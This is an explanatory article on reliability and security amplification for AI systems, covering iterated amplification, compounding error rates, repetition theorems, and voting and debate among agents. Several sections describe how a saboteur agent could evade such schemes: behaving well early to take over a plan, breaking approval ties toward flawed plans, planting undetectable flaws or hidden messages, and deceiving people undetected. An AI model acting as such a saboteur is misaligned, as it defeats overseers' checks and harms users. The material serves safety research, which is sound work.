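# Reliability amplification and security amplification: combining many AI calls to remove rare failures and resist attacks

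## Background: building a trustworthy system out of many fallible AI calls

Reliability amplification and security amplification are two problems in AI safety that the researcher Paul Christiano posed in October 2016. The goal in both is to combine many runs of an AI system that nearly always behaves well into a larger system that behaves well more dependably. Reliability amplification deals with failures that happen by chance, whatever the input, while security amplification deals with inputs that make the system fail every time.

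An agent, or policy, is a rule that turns what a system observes into what it does. Here the agent is usually one AI model, and sometimes one simulated human. A call is one run of an agent on one input.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano ran into both problems while working out how to train AI systems for tasks that no person can do or check. Training needs a signal that grades what the model does. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can supply the right labels for photographs, but neither can grade the design of a city's transit system or the defence of a large computer network. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls such tasks "beyond human scale". It proposes iterated amplification, which builds the missing signal out of pieces small enough for a person to handle.

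It works in three steps:

1. Start with a weak agent.
2. Give a person many calls to that agent. The person splits a hard question into easier ones, puts each to a copy of the agent, and assembles the replies into an answer. The person and the copies together make a system that is slower than the agent and stronger. This is capability amplification.
3. Train a single fast model to produce directly the answers that the slow system produced. This is distillation. The new model replaces the weak agent, and the loop starts again.

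Christiano illustrates the middle step with the question of whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. The agent can't answer this directly, so the person asks how solubility is measured and learns that it is the amount that dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks how much of each dissolves in a litre. From the answers, 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar, the person can work out that sugar is about six times more soluble, though no single call gave that answer.

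The same approach should work on larger tasks. In OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language summary of the method, a person splits the job of defending a network into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those attacks might interact. Further splitting leads to questions a person can answer, such as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The method assumes that people can split tasks this way and that they can do the smallest pieces.

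Distillation keeps repeated amplification from taking too long. In Christiano's 2016 setup, the agent takes a second to answer and the amplified system may take a day, which is enough time for 86,400 one-second calls in a row. Without distillation, a second round would turn each of those calls into a day-long job, and one answer would take about 237 years. Distillation turns the day-long system back into a one-second model before the next round begins.

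In the 2018 paper, H is the human expert, X is the agent, and Amplify^H(X) is the two working together. To answer a question, H asks X a fixed number of subquestions and uses the replies to give a final answer. X then learns to predict that final answer. To reduce the expert's workload, another model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines replies, and this imitator generates the training data for X. At the start X answers at random, so H can answer only the easiest questions, which need no help. Once X learns to answer those, H can use its help with slightly harder ones, and the range of questions they can answer gradually grows. If all goes well, the final model approximates what an exponentially large team of copies of H would have said.

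Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. Amplified training did almost as well as ordinary training on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of demonstrations of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. These results are weaker evidence about safety than about learning, because a hard-coded algorithm played the part of the human and the only errors came from ignorance. The training loop can recover from such errors, since it began with an agent that knew nothing. The experiments did not test whether it can also recover when a participant occasionally works against the rest.

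### How errors compound

Christiano worried about a participant like that. Combining calls makes a system more capable, but combining them naively also makes it less reliable. In his example, a combination of agents that are each rarely bad is bad with 10% probability. *Iterated Amplification*, part of a textbook from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), works through the example with a system that combines ten calls, each of which misbehaves 1% of the time. If any single failure ruins the result, the system fails 9.6% of the time.

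Write ε for the chance that one call misbehaves, and suppose the errors are independent, meaning that one call's failure says nothing about whether another will fail. The chance that all n calls behave well is then (1−ε)^n:

| Number of calls (n) | ε = 1% | ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36.8% |

Making each call ten times more reliable lets a system make only about ten times as many calls before a failure becomes more likely than not. At a 1% failure rate, the chance that every call succeeds drops below 50% at 69 calls, and at a 0.1% rate it does so at 693.

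The chance that at least one of n calls fails is at most n times ε, whether or not the errors are independent. This gives the round figure of 10% for ten calls. If the ten calls always failed together, the system would fail only 1% of the time. Correlated errors therefore make a long chain of calls more reliable, but they make voting much less effective.

Failure rates grow quickly when the loop is repeated. Suppose each round combines ten calls, and distillation copies the resulting behaviour perfectly, including its failures. An agent that starts with a 1% failure rate fails 9.6% of the time after one round, 63% after two, and more than 99.9% after three. Starting with a much lower failure rate only delays this. If one call in a million fails, a system that makes 86,400 calls in a day fails about 8% of the time after one round, and almost always after a second round of the same size.

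This undercuts the main argument that iterated amplification is safe, which is an induction. The first agent is well-behaved, and if amplification and distillation each preserve good behaviour, then every later agent is well-behaved too. But in practice "well-behaved" can only mean "well-behaved with high probability", and Christiano noted in 2017 that the error probability could grow exponentially as the induction proceeds.

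### What counts as misbehaving

Should one bad call really ruin everything? That depends on what "bad" means, and Christiano had something narrower in mind than a wrong answer.

In 2016 he called a good agent "benign." A benign agent tries to act on its user's preferences and doesn't work against the user. It may still lack knowledge or misunderstand what the user wants. The agent that didn't know whether salt or sugar dissolves better, for example, was benign.

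Christiano later preferred the term "corrigible", which people in the field had often used for narrow behaviours such as respecting an off-switch. His *Corrigibility* (2017) uses it more broadly, for an agent that helps its user find out whether they built the right AI, correct its mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in control. By 2018, writing about agents that converse by text, he was describing corrigible behaviour as being honest, volunteering useful information and following instructions.

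In the salt and sugar example, an agent that doesn't know the answer about sugar says so, and the person can try another way. An agent bent on sabotage says 200 grams. That number is believable and reverses the answer, and a person who knew enough to reject it would not have needed to ask. The error can also spread. If the salt question was part of a larger question, the copy that asked it passes on the false answer without knowing it is false.

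The rule that any bad call spoils the whole is a worst case, though. Many bad replies would be absurd enough to notice, or would turn out not to matter. One could imagine a way of combining calls that loses no reliability as more are added. Christiano thought designing one was strictly harder than solving reliability separately, so he treated reliability as its own problem, which seems sensible. But (1−ε)^n then describes only the naive combination, and a cleverer one might do better.

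The formula makes a deeper assumption, that misbehaviour is all or nothing. Agents could instead be slightly bad and get a little worse each round. *Corrigibility* argues that small errors shrink if the agent is corrigible. Such an agent may have its user's preferences slightly wrong, but it knows that the user would want the error fixed. It therefore helps to fix it, and when it helps to build a successor, it tries to build one that matches the user better. Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction, and only a large disturbance takes an agent out of it. For this reason he thinks it fair to treat failures as discrete events with probability ε, and says that his posts on reliability and security should have argued for corrigibility where they argued for benignity.

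Christiano also says the argument is "not at all formal", and he is right. If it fails, and small faults accumulate instead of disappearing, then counting bad calls is the wrong way to measure the danger. Even if it holds, reliability and security amplification still need to be solved because, as he grants, an agent that has learned to be corrigible can fail to be corrigible, just as it can fail at anything else it has learned.

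### Bad luck and bad inputs

Christiano gave his clearest illustration of the two kinds of failure in 2018, when he imagined many copies of himself working together on a problem. Each copy makes an honest effort to help the group, but he supposes that on one day in a million a copy might feel "an irresistible urge to watch the world burn".

If ten copies work together and their urges are independent, the chance that at least one has the urge on a given day is about one in 100,000, ten times higher than for a single copy. The chance that two or more have it on the same day is about one in 22 billion. Whether adding copies helps therefore depends on how many saboteurs the group can withstand. The group is about 22,000 times safer than a single copy if the other nine can overrule one saboteur, but less safe if one is enough to wreck the work. Reliability amplification is the problem of combining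 copies so that the group can withstand a rare saboteur. In 2016, Christiano proposed having three agents discuss a decision and vote on it. He thought the problem was probably solvable, and illustrated it with a smaller improvement, from one day in a million to one in a billion.

Now suppose somebody shows the group a clever argument for sabotaging the project, one that would persuade Christiano. All ten copies read it and are persuaded, so a vote would unanimously favor sabotage. A thousand copies would do no better, because the failure isn't random.

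Christiano calls such an input an attack, even if nobody designed it. His 2016 examples of what can make human judgment go badly wrong include trickery, threats, and bugs in the interface people use to give their verdicts. A model that imitates a person well inherits these weaknesses, because it also imitates what the person does when tricked. Worse, a system heavily optimized to win human approval will tend to drift towards inputs that make people approve of things they shouldn't.

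For this reason Christiano suggests measuring security more by how hard it is to find a bad input than by what fraction of inputs are bad. One fatal sentence among trillions is a negligible fraction, but the system is still insecure if an adversary can work out what that sentence is. Security amplification is the problem of combining agents so that finding an attack on the group is much harder than finding one on a single member. Having more copies read the same text won't achieve this, so what the copies see has to change. In Christiano's candidate method, meta-execution, each copy handles only small pieces of the input.

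In real AI models, there is no sharp line between the two kinds of failure. A model might misbehave once in a million runs on most inputs, three times in ten on a few, and every time on a handful. Reliability amplification is meant to reduce failure rates that are already low, while security amplification is meant for inputs where the rate is high. The two are easy to confuse. CeSIA, for example, introduces reliability amplification as a remedy for an AI that goes wrong "especially when faced with rare or unusual inputs", and suggests having three instances of the same language model read a patient's symptoms and taking the majority diagnosis. That helps if one instance slipped by chance. But if the symptoms are unusual in a way that misleads the model, all three instances will probably be misled, and their agreement could wrongly reassure the doctor.

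Christiano posted about the reliability problem on 20 October 2016 and the security problem on 26 October, a few weeks after a post on capability amplification. The 2018 post with the ten copies returned to security and also discussed universality, the question of whether combining enough simple steps can reach any level of intelligence or gets stuck at some point. The reliability and security posts were republished in early 2019 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two sites where much of this discussion takes place. At some point Christiano added a note that meta-execution on its own cannot work, though he still found the basic approach plausible. Interest then faded, and one reader who later searched LessWrong for "security amplification" and "meta-execution" found a single passing reference in three years.

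People still build systems out of many AI calls, and are still tempted to answer any worry about how these systems behave by making more calls. That might work against random failures, but it plainly doesn't work against a persuasive argument, at least if every copy reads the argument. Which failures can more calls remove, and under what assumptions?

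## Error reduction by repetition in algorithms, proofs and cryptography

Theoretical computer science offers a way to make one sort of unreliable component, the randomized algorithm, much more reliable through repetition. A randomized algorithm makes random choices as it runs, so it can give different answers to the same question on different runs. If an algorithm answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability 2/3 on every question, running it 101 times and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of a wrong answer from one in three to about one in 3,700.

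### Voting over coin tosses

The proof is short. Write 1/2 + γ for the chance that a single run is right, so that γ, the margin over guessing, is 1/6 here. Bun (2023), in *Lecture Notes 16*, written for a complexity theory course, argues as follows:

1. Over k runs, the expected number of right answers is at least k/2 + γk.
2. The majority can be wrong only if k/2 or fewer runs are right, which puts the count at least γk below its expected value.
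3. Hoeffding's inequality, one of a family of results that go by the name of Chernoff bounds, limits how often that happens. If k independent quantities each lie between 0 and 1, their sum misses its expected value by t or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2t²/k).
4. Setting t = γk gives an error of at most 2·exp(−2γ²k), which is 2·exp(−k/18) when γ is 1/6.

The number of runs sits in the exponent, so the error falls exponentially:

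| Runs | Actual error of the majority | Hoeffding's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | above 100% |
| 11 | 12.2% | above 100% |
| 51 | 0.69% | 11.8% |
| 101 | 0.027% | 0.73% |
| 201 | 0.00006% | 0.0028% |

The bound is pessimistic, but it still guarantees an error below one in a thousand after 137 runs and below one in a million after 262. Each further thousandfold reduction takes about 125 more runs.

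Because the bound depends on the square of the margin, an algorithm that is right 51% of the time needs about 38,000 runs to get the same one-in-a-thousand guarantee. At exactly 50%, voting doesn't help, and below 50%, more votes make the wrong answer more likely.

Some algorithms can err in only one direction, and reducing their errors by repetition takes even less computation. The Miller-Rabin test, which is used in practice to find prime numbers, picks a random number and uses it to look for evidence that a number N is not prime. If N is prime, no such evidence exists, so the test always accepts it, as University of Waterloo's *Randomized Computation* explains. If N is an odd number that is not prime, one round fails to find evidence at most a quarter of the time, so the chance that ten rounds all fail is below one in a million. The rounds don't need to vote, because a single random number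 that exposes N, called a witness, proves that N is not prime even if every other round found nothing.

An algorithm that produces a checkable witness doesn't have to succeed more than half the time. If each run has a 1% chance of finding a witness, 688 independent runs bring the chance of missing it below one in a thousand. An AI model that writes proofs for a computer to check has the same advantage, since only one proof has to pass. Christiano's agents mostly lack it. For example, the copy that gives an honest figure for the solubility of sugar can't attach anything that distinguishes it from the saboteur's figure.

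### Fresh coins, and every input

*Modeling randomized computation*, a chapter of the computer scientist Boaz Barak's textbook, states the two premises that voting relies on. Each run must use "fresh and independent random coins", and the algorithm must be correct with probability above 1/2 on every possible input, which is a much stronger requirement than exceeding 1/2 on average.

The same chapter treats a randomized algorithm as a deterministic program with two inputs, the question x and a string of coin tosses r, which makes the reason clear. Repetition redraws r but keeps x the same, so it can remove only the errors that come from an unlucky r. A program that is always right on two thirds of questions and always wrong on the rest also averages 2/3 accuracy, but repeating it won't improve that.

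Where the every-input premise does hold, repetition can also protect against an adversary who chooses the inputs. Suppose the inputs are 1,000 bits long, about the length of a sentence, so there are 2^1000 of them. By the bound above, 12,531 runs push the probability of a wrong majority on each input below a tenth of 1/2^1000. Summed over all the inputs, these probabilities total less than a tenth. So with probability at least 90%, one set of coin tosses, drawn once and reused for every input, gives the right majority on all of them. Even an adversary who knew the coin tosses could not then find a bad input, because none would exist.

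That is security in Christiano's sense, and it came from the same repetition that gave reliability. If AI models had a greater than 1/2 chance of being correct on each possible input, yes-or-no questions would not need a separate theory of security amplification.

### Proofs against a cheating prover

Repetition can work against a deliberate opponent as well as against random errors. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a statement is true, and the verifier asks random questions. The soundness error, ε, is the best chance a cheating prover has of getting the verifier to accept a false statement.

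Suppose a wine merchant claims that two bottles hold different wines, and a customer can't taste any difference. The customer secretly tosses a coin to choose a bottle, pours a glass from it out of the merchant's sight, and asks the merchant which bottle it came from. An expert merchant can always tell if the wines differ. If they are the same, the merchant has to guess, so a lying merchant passes each round with probability ε = 1/2. After twenty rounds, one after another, the probability that a lying merchant has passed them all is 1/2^20, about one in a million.

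Multiplying the chances of passing each round is valid even though the merchant lies in every round. The customer tosses a new coin after the previous round has ended, so whatever the merchant has learned or planned, the chance of passing the next round is still at most 1/2. The argument requires the customer's coin tosses to be independent, but not the merchant's lies.

Sequential repetition is slow because each round starts only after the last one ends. Parallel repetition runs all the rounds at once, and with a single all-powerful prover, the error still falls exponentially.

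Reducing error by repetition becomes surprisingly hard with two provers, who agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot communicate during the game. Researchers first conjectured that if the provers' best chance of winning one game is v, their chance of winning n copies at once is at most v^n. Lance Fortnow found a counterexample in 1989, and in 1991 Uriel Feige gave a game in which winning two copies at once is no harder than winning one.

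Holenstein, in *Parallel Repetition*, works through a small game that shows how this can happen, a variation on Fortnow's. Alice and Bob each receive a bit. The referee picks (0,0), (0,1) or (1,0) with equal probability, and each player replies with a bit:

- If both received 0, exactly one of them must reply 1.
- If one of them received 1, the other must reply 0.

The players' best chance of winning is 2/3, which they can get by always replying 0. They can also win two copies played at once with probability 2/3, rather than the 4/9 they would get if the outcomes were independent. To do this, each player answers the first copy with the bit received in the second, and the second copy with the bit received in the first. The winning condition is then the same for both copies, so the players win both or lose both, even though the referee drew the questions independently.

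Ran Raz proved in *A parallel repetition theorem* (1998) that repetition does help. For any such game with v below 1, the chance of winning every copy falls exponentially, though more slowly than v^n.

Holenstein's simplified proof argues by contradiction. Suppose the provers have a strategy for n copies under which, once they have won some copies, they win each of the others with probability well above v. To play a single copy, each prover could place their real question in one of the n copies, invent questions for the other n−1 as if they had won some of those, and give the strategy's answer to the real question. They would then win a single copy with probability above v, which is impossible. The difficulty is that the provers must invent matching questions without communicating, and much of the proof shows that randomness they shared in advance lets them nearly do this.

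The resulting guarantee is weak. Holenstein's bound on winning n copies is

(1 − (1−v)³/6000)^(n/log s),

where s counts the possible pairs of replies and the logarithm is to base 2. In the little game above v is 2/3 and s is 4, so the bound drops below one half only after about 225,000 copies. The formula v^n would have got there with two. Holenstein didn't try to improve the constant 6,000, and the truth for this game is surely much better than the bound. Still, some of the slowness is real. Feige and Oleg Verbitsky constructed games in which the number of copies needed grows almost as fast as log s, so longer answers can make repetition less effective. Raz himself showed in 2008 that a rate like the naive one, even allowing for a constant factor in the number of copies, is not available in general. *No Strong Parallel Repetition with Entangled and Non-signaling Provers* (2009) extends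 that negative result to provers who share entangled quantum particles.

These results assume that the referee draws each pair of questions independently. Drawing correlated pairs would use less randomness, but *A No-Go Theorem for Derandomized Parallel Repetition* (2016) rules out some ways of proving that this still reduces error.

### Weaker cheaters, worse guarantees

Parallel repetition may not reduce error at all in an interactive argument, which is a proof system that is sound only against provers who can't break the underlying cryptography. Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor, in *Does parallel repetition reduce the error in computationally sound protocols?*, note that people seemed to assume parallel repetition would work here too. They constructed four-message protocols whose error does not fall however many copies run in parallel, up to any computationally feasible number. In three-message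 protocols, the error does fall exponentially.

In a talk, Haitner (2009) explained the failure with locked safes. The verifier locks a random bit in a safe and gives it to the prover, who must hand back a different safe. Both sides then produce their keys, and the prover wins if the two safes hold the same bit. A cheater who can't see into the verifier's safe has to guess, and wins half the time. If two copies run at once, the cheater can give the first verifier's safe to the second and the second's to the first, then pass on the keys when they arrive, without knowing beforehand what either safe holds. Both verifiers accept whenever their bits match, which is still half the time.

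*A Tight Parallel Repetition Theorem for Partially Simulatable Interactive Arguments* (2021) explains why Raz's style of proof fails here. Turning a strategy for many copies into a strategy for one requires simulating the other copies convincingly. This is hard for two isolated provers because they can't communicate, and for a bounded prover because it may not have the computing power.

When parallel repetition fails to reduce the error of an interactive argument, a small change to the verifier can make it work. In *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for Any Interactive Argument*, Haitner has each verifier occasionally stop early, at random, and accept. This makes each copy slightly easier to fool, but repetition now reduces the error, roughly because a copy that has already stopped and accepted is easy to simulate in the security proof. Making each part slightly worse can therefore make the whole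 safer, which would have been hard to guess from the error rates of the parts.

### Making an attacker solve every puzzle

Cryptographers also use repetition to make problems harder. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. It is weak if every efficient attacker fails on at least a modest share of random inputs, such as 1%, and strong if every efficient attacker fails on nearly all of them. Multiplication is plausibly a weak one-way function, because many products of two random numbers are easy to factor, but the product of two large primes seems hard to factor.

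Andrew Yao showed in the early 1980s how to build a strong one-way function from a weak one, f. The new function applies f to k random inputs, and an attacker succeeds only by reversing all k results. An attacker who reverses each result with probability 99%, and treats them separately, reverses all of 1,000 results with probability 0.004%. By the same arithmetic, a chain of 1,000 AI calls with a 1% failure rate will almost certainly fail, but here the effect helps the defender because the attacker must succeed every time.

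Handling the puzzles jointly, as Alice and Bob did, wouldn't help an attacker much. Anyone who could break the bundle could use the same attack on a single puzzle by putting it in a random slot, making up the other 999, and trying again with new filler if the attack fails. Making up filler is easy because f is easy to compute. It was harder in the earlier cases, which required coordinating with an absent partner or predicting a verifier's next message. So if the bundle were easy to break, single puzzles could be broken more often than the weak assumption allows.

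Yao's construction works even when a weak one-way function is easy to reverse on 99% of inputs, because the attacker can't influence which inputs come up. In an interactive proof, the verifier likewise chooses the questions.

An attacker on an AI system writes the input. If 1% of inputs break the model, the attacker can send one of those, and every copy of the model receives the same input. The defender can still randomize what happens after the input arrives, for instance which parts of it each call reads, but the theorems above don't cover that case.

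### Barak's comparison with AI models

Barak compared this theory with the record of actual AI models in a forum comment on Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023). He wrote that progress on reliability was very slow compared with what we would want. With randomized algorithms, noisy communication lines and many other engineered systems, cutting the failure probability to δ increases the resources needed by a factor of only about log(1/δ). With neural networks, using k times as much computation had only multiplied the error by about k^(−α), with α less than one. If α were 1/2, making errors a thousand times rarer would take a million times the computation, whereas voting can reduce the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million with less than double the computation.

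Barak expected AI to do things 10 or 100 times more impressive before it reached 99.9% reliability on what it could already do. He found this somewhat reassuring, because an AI would have to be very reliable to deceive people without getting caught. Someone in the same thread disputed that reassurance, arguing that people are unreliable too, yet some manage to go undercover or plan coups by following simple rules and taking extra care when it matters, and an AI might do the same. Barak agreed that future systems would probably spend more effort on harder or more important questions, as many already do, but he knew of no way to make that effort improve reliability at the logarithmic rate.

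The comparison isn't quite exact, because Barak's figure for neural networks describes how the average error changes as people build bigger systems, while the voting theorem describes how the error on one input changes as the same program runs again. Anyone can run a model 101 times and count votes. If the runs are independent and each is right two thirds of the time on a yes-or-no question, the table near the start of this section applies to the model as it does to any other program. If voting doesn't make a model reliable on every question, the failures must be on the other questions, which it usually gets wrong.

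## Reliability amplification: three agents, a discussion and a vote

In Christiano's scheme for reliability amplification, the agents talk first and then vote on one another's proposals. They would write plans, advice and computer code, which are harder to tally than yes-or-no answers because two honest agents will rarely write the same thing.

### The problem stated exactly

Christiano starts with a distribution over policies, A, from which policies are drawn at random. He assumes that A is within a small distance ε of a distribution over only benign policies. The problem is to use A to implement a new distribution, A⁺, that is within a distance δ of a benign policy of similar capability, where δ is far smaller than ε.

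The distance here is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Suppose lottery A produces a saboteur 1% of the time and otherwise draws from the same benign policies, with the same odds, as lottery B. The event "the policy is a saboteur" then has probability 1% under A and zero under B. No other event has a larger gap, so the distance is 1%.

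If a lottery A is at distance ε from a benign lottery B, then drawing from A is equivalent to drawing a benign policy with probability 1−ε and an arbitrary policy with probability ε. To see why, take the smaller of the probabilities that A and B give each policy. These smaller probabilities add up to 1−ε, and they cover only benign policies, because B contains no others. The rest of A's probability adds up to ε. The definition doesn't restrict which policies make up this remainder, so Christiano assumes the worst, a policy that actively works against the user.

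Christiano defined "implement" broadly in *Capability amplification* (2016). The process can run and copy any number of agents that use the policy, and it can also use human thought and any other tools, as long as it finishes within a day.

Requiring similar capability rules out the trivial solution of an agent that never does anything, which would be perfectly benign. A policy counts as benign only if it is benign on every input. If every policy in A has even one input sentence that makes it act against its user, then A contains no benign policies, and its distance from a benign lottery is 1. An AI model that some prompt reliably breaks therefore falls under security amplification, however obscure the prompt.

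### One decision

For a single decision, the scheme has five steps:

1. Draw three agents from A.
2. Let them talk for a while.
3. Have each agent propose an action.
4. Hold an approval vote, in which each agent approves as many of the three proposals as it likes.
5. Choose at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

Christiano thought this was the natural approach, and wrote that if no variant of it worked, he wasn't sure what else to try. He also built it into his code for ALBA, an early form of iterated amplification.

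If the three draws are independent, the number of bad agents in the group has these probabilities:

| Bad agents | Probability | When ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1−ε)³ | 97.03% |
| One | 3ε(1−ε)² | 2.94% |
| Two or three | 3ε² − 2ε³ | 0.03% |

If none of the three agents is bad, any of their proposals is acceptable. If two are bad, they can approve each other's proposals and outvote the good agent, but Christiano ignores this case because it is so rare. If one agent in a million is bad, about three groups in a trillion will have two bad agents.

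Whether three agents are more reliable than one depends mainly on the case of one bad agent and two good ones. If the group picked a proposal at random, it would choose the bad agent's proposal a third of the time. Since a group contains a single bad agent with probability of about 3ε, it would fail with probability of about ε, and three agents would be no safer than one. To do better, the good agents have to recognize each other, or at least good proposals, more often than chance.

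Voting can also do worse than picking a proposal at random. Suppose the good agents find all three proposals plausible and approve them all, while the bad agent approves only its own. The good proposals get two approvals each and the bad one gets three. The bad proposal then wins whenever one of the three agents is bad, so the group fails almost three times as often as a single agent would.

A simple model shows how much judgment the good agents need. Let them always approve each other's proposals, and let each be fooled by the bad proposal with probability p, independently of the other. If neither is fooled, the bad proposal loses by one approval to two. If one is fooled, all three proposals tie at two approvals, and the bad one wins a third of the time. If both are fooled, it wins outright. Its overall chance of winning is (2/3)p(1−p) + p², which gives the following results when 1% of agents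 are bad:

| Chance that a good agent is fooled | Chance that the bad proposal wins | Chance that the group fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.24% |
| 25% | 19% | 0.58% |
| 41% | 33% | 1.00% |
| 50% | 42% | 1.25% |
| 100% | 100% | 2.97% |

The system is as reliable as a single agent if good agents fall for a saboteur's proposal about 41% of the time. If they fell for it half the time, the system would be slightly less reliable than a single agent.

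Christiano hoped that even a modest advantage could produce a large gain in reliability if the procedure were repeated, with groups of three replacing single agents. In the model, if each good agent is fooled 10% of the time, a group of three fails 0.24% of the time, and three such groups voting together fail about 0.05% of the time.

This calculation is optimistic because it assumes the two good agents are fooled independently, when an argument that fools one will often fool the other. If they are always fooled together, the bad proposal wins with probability p, and the break-even point falls to about a third. The draws may not be independent either, particularly if all three agents are copies of one AI model.

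### A sequence of decisions

Most tasks take many actions. The obvious way to extend the scheme is to have the agents vote before each one, but this works poorly when the right action depends on a plan that only one agent has in mind.

Suppose three agents have to build a bridge, and one plans a suspension bridge, another an arch, and the third a row of piers. Each proposes a sensible first step towards its own design. They vote, and start on the anchors for the suspension cables. From then on, only the first agent knows the plan. The others still vote, but they must take most of its proposals on trust. If the first agent fails halfway through, the others may not notice, and even if they do, they don't know how to finish the bridge.

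A saboteur could exploit this by behaving well at the start. If its first step is as good as the others', its plan wins a third of the time. A group contains one saboteur with probability about 3ε, so a saboteur ends up in charge with probability about ε, which is the failure rate the group was supposed to reduce. The agents' skill at spotting bad proposals doesn't help, because the saboteur hasn't made one yet.

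Christiano argues that the agents need a consensus state. For any private state one agent could build up, such as a plan or an understanding of the problem, the group must be able to develop a shared state that serves the same purpose. The bridge builders would agree on one design, and each would learn it well enough to continue if another failed. It would also be enough for pairs of agents to share a plan, as long as the third could settle any later disagreement between them.

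Christiano does not give a method for meeting this requirement. Agents that communicate in text could write the plan down, but a written plan leaves out whatever its author knew but did not think to mention. A saboteur could also help write it.

Consensus may be hardest to reach on the tasks that amplification is meant for. *Capability amplification* considers a textbook on general relativity written by people who each have one day and have never encountered calculus. None of them could understand the subject in a day, so the group would have to spread the understanding across many people. To protect the project against a saboteur, the group would also need enough redundancy that no part of the understanding depended on one person.

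### Ninety-nine good answers and one bad one

Engineers have a standard method for handling unreliable computers, which is to do the calculation three times and take the majority result. This triples the computation and reduces the error rate from ε to about 3ε². The three-way medical diagnosis that CeSIA suggests follows this method. Christiano stresses that his problem is harder, first because the method depends on a single correct result that every working computer will reach.

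He gives an example with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each agent picks one of the 100 at random. Three agents will give three different answers 97% of the time, so there is usually no majority. With a thousand agents, each answer would turn up about ten times, including the bad one, so counting votes wouldn't help identify it. If the agents with good answers can't agree with one another either, no procedure can reduce the failure rate below 1%.

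This example satisfies the formal definition, so it also shows that the problem has no general solution. Christiano says that anyone who formalized the problem as he stated it would find it impossible. A solution needs the further assumption that good agents can agree on one of the good answers.

This assumption seems reasonable in many cases. Agents can read each other's answers, and someone who had planned to repair a bridge with steel would probably accept a plan to repair it with concrete and reject a plan to blow it up. Other bad answers are much harder to recognize. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) points out that a program can contain a security hole, or a picture can contain a secret message, that provably nobody can detect by inspecting the output. Such outputs would fool the good agents nearly every time, and the approval vote would do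 more harm than good.

Kalai and colleagues use a different kind of evidence, the probability that each model assigns to an output. A picture with a hidden message may look ordinary, but the model that hid the message is far more likely to produce that exact picture than an honest model is.

The simplest version of their idea works with three models, of which two are safe. For each possible output, take the middle of the three probabilities, then rescale these middle values so that they add up to one. A single malicious model can't do much damage, because the middle value is never higher than the larger of the two safe models' probabilities. How safe the result is depends on how much the safe models overlap. To measure the overlap, take the smaller of their two probabilities for each output and add these up over all outputs. The chance of an unsafe output is then at most

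(r₁ + r₂) / overlap,

where r₁ and r₂ are the chances that each safe model produces something unsafe by itself. If both chances are one in a million and the overlap is a half, the combination is unsafe at most four times in a million, whatever the third model does. If the overlap is only one in 10,000, the guarantee weakens to 2%.

In Christiano's example, two good agents that have settled on different answers don't overlap at all, so the bound guarantees nothing. Real language models may also overlap very little, even when they are benign, which Kalai and colleagues call a crucial limitation. Their practical algorithm gives no answer when it can't find enough agreement.

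Christiano uses discussion to create the agreement the agents lack at the start. After talking, two agents with different good answers might both be willing to give the same one.

### Unequal abilities and less time

Discussion also lets a bad agent influence the good ones, so Christiano assumes that the agents have roughly equal abilities. He thinks any scheme probably needs this assumption. Suppose the lottery produces a friendly human with probability 1−ε and a malicious superintelligence with probability ε. If two humans and the superintelligence held a discussion, the superintelligence would probably have far more influence than its one vote gives it.

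The superintelligence could do harm even if the humans always rejected its proposal. If each human approves both human proposals, these tie at two approvals each, and the superintelligence can break the tie by approving one. If it sees a flaw in one plan that the humans have missed, it can choose that plan. A bad agent no smarter than the humans would be less dangerous, because the humans could see which plan was better and vote accordingly.

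A saboteur who can only break ties does limited damage. If each human plan has a small chance f of containing a hidden flaw, a random choice between two plans picks a flawed one with probability f. A saboteur who always picks a flawed plan when there is one raises this to about 2f. The discussion is more dangerous, because a clever saboteur can use it to put flaws into the humans' plans before they propose them. Removing the discussion would prevent this, but the agents would also lose their means of reaching consensus.

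Experiments with language models give some reason to worry about how agents influence one another in discussion. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a finding by Wu and colleagues that weak models corrected only 3.6% of stance biases during discussions, and takes this as a sign that models tend to abandon correct judgments and conform to the majority. Conformity could help when two of the three agents are good, since the majority is then right. But agents that give up correct views under social pressure are poor judges of proposals, and a saboteur needs to persuade only one of them to have a majority.

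Ordinary redundancy only repeats the same calculation. The last difference is that Christiano's agents also have to argue about the proposals and criticize one another's choices, which leaves each of them less time to think about its own. He wasn't sure the group could make up for this loss. The definition requires a policy of similar capability, so if the group loses too much, capability amplification will have to make up the difference, which will reduce reliability somewhat.

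### Does the discussion help?

Researchers now often have language models discuss a question before they vote on the answer, a method called multi-agent debate. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Several models answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. After a few rounds, the majority answer wins. This is close to Christiano's scheme, except that the models vote through their final answers instead of separately approving or rejecting one another's proposals.

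*Debate or Vote* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that discussion achieves little. In its model, each agent has a degree of belief in each possible answer and updates these beliefs after seeing its peers' answers. Suppose an agent gives 60% to the right answer, and its peers also give it 60% on average. About 60% of the answers it sees will then be right. Some rounds will raise its confidence and others will lower it, but on average it stays at 60%. This kind of process is called a martingale. Under these assumptions, voting accounts for essentially all the improvement in accuracy. In the paper's experiments, belief in the right answer stayed nearly flat from round to round.

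Discussion becomes harmful in this model if one of the three agents is a saboteur. If two good agents each give 90% to the right answer, while the third gives it 0% and always argues for a wrong one, then each good agent's peers average only 45%, so its own belief will tend to fall. To defend against this, an agent has to judge what its peers say instead of merely counting their opinions.

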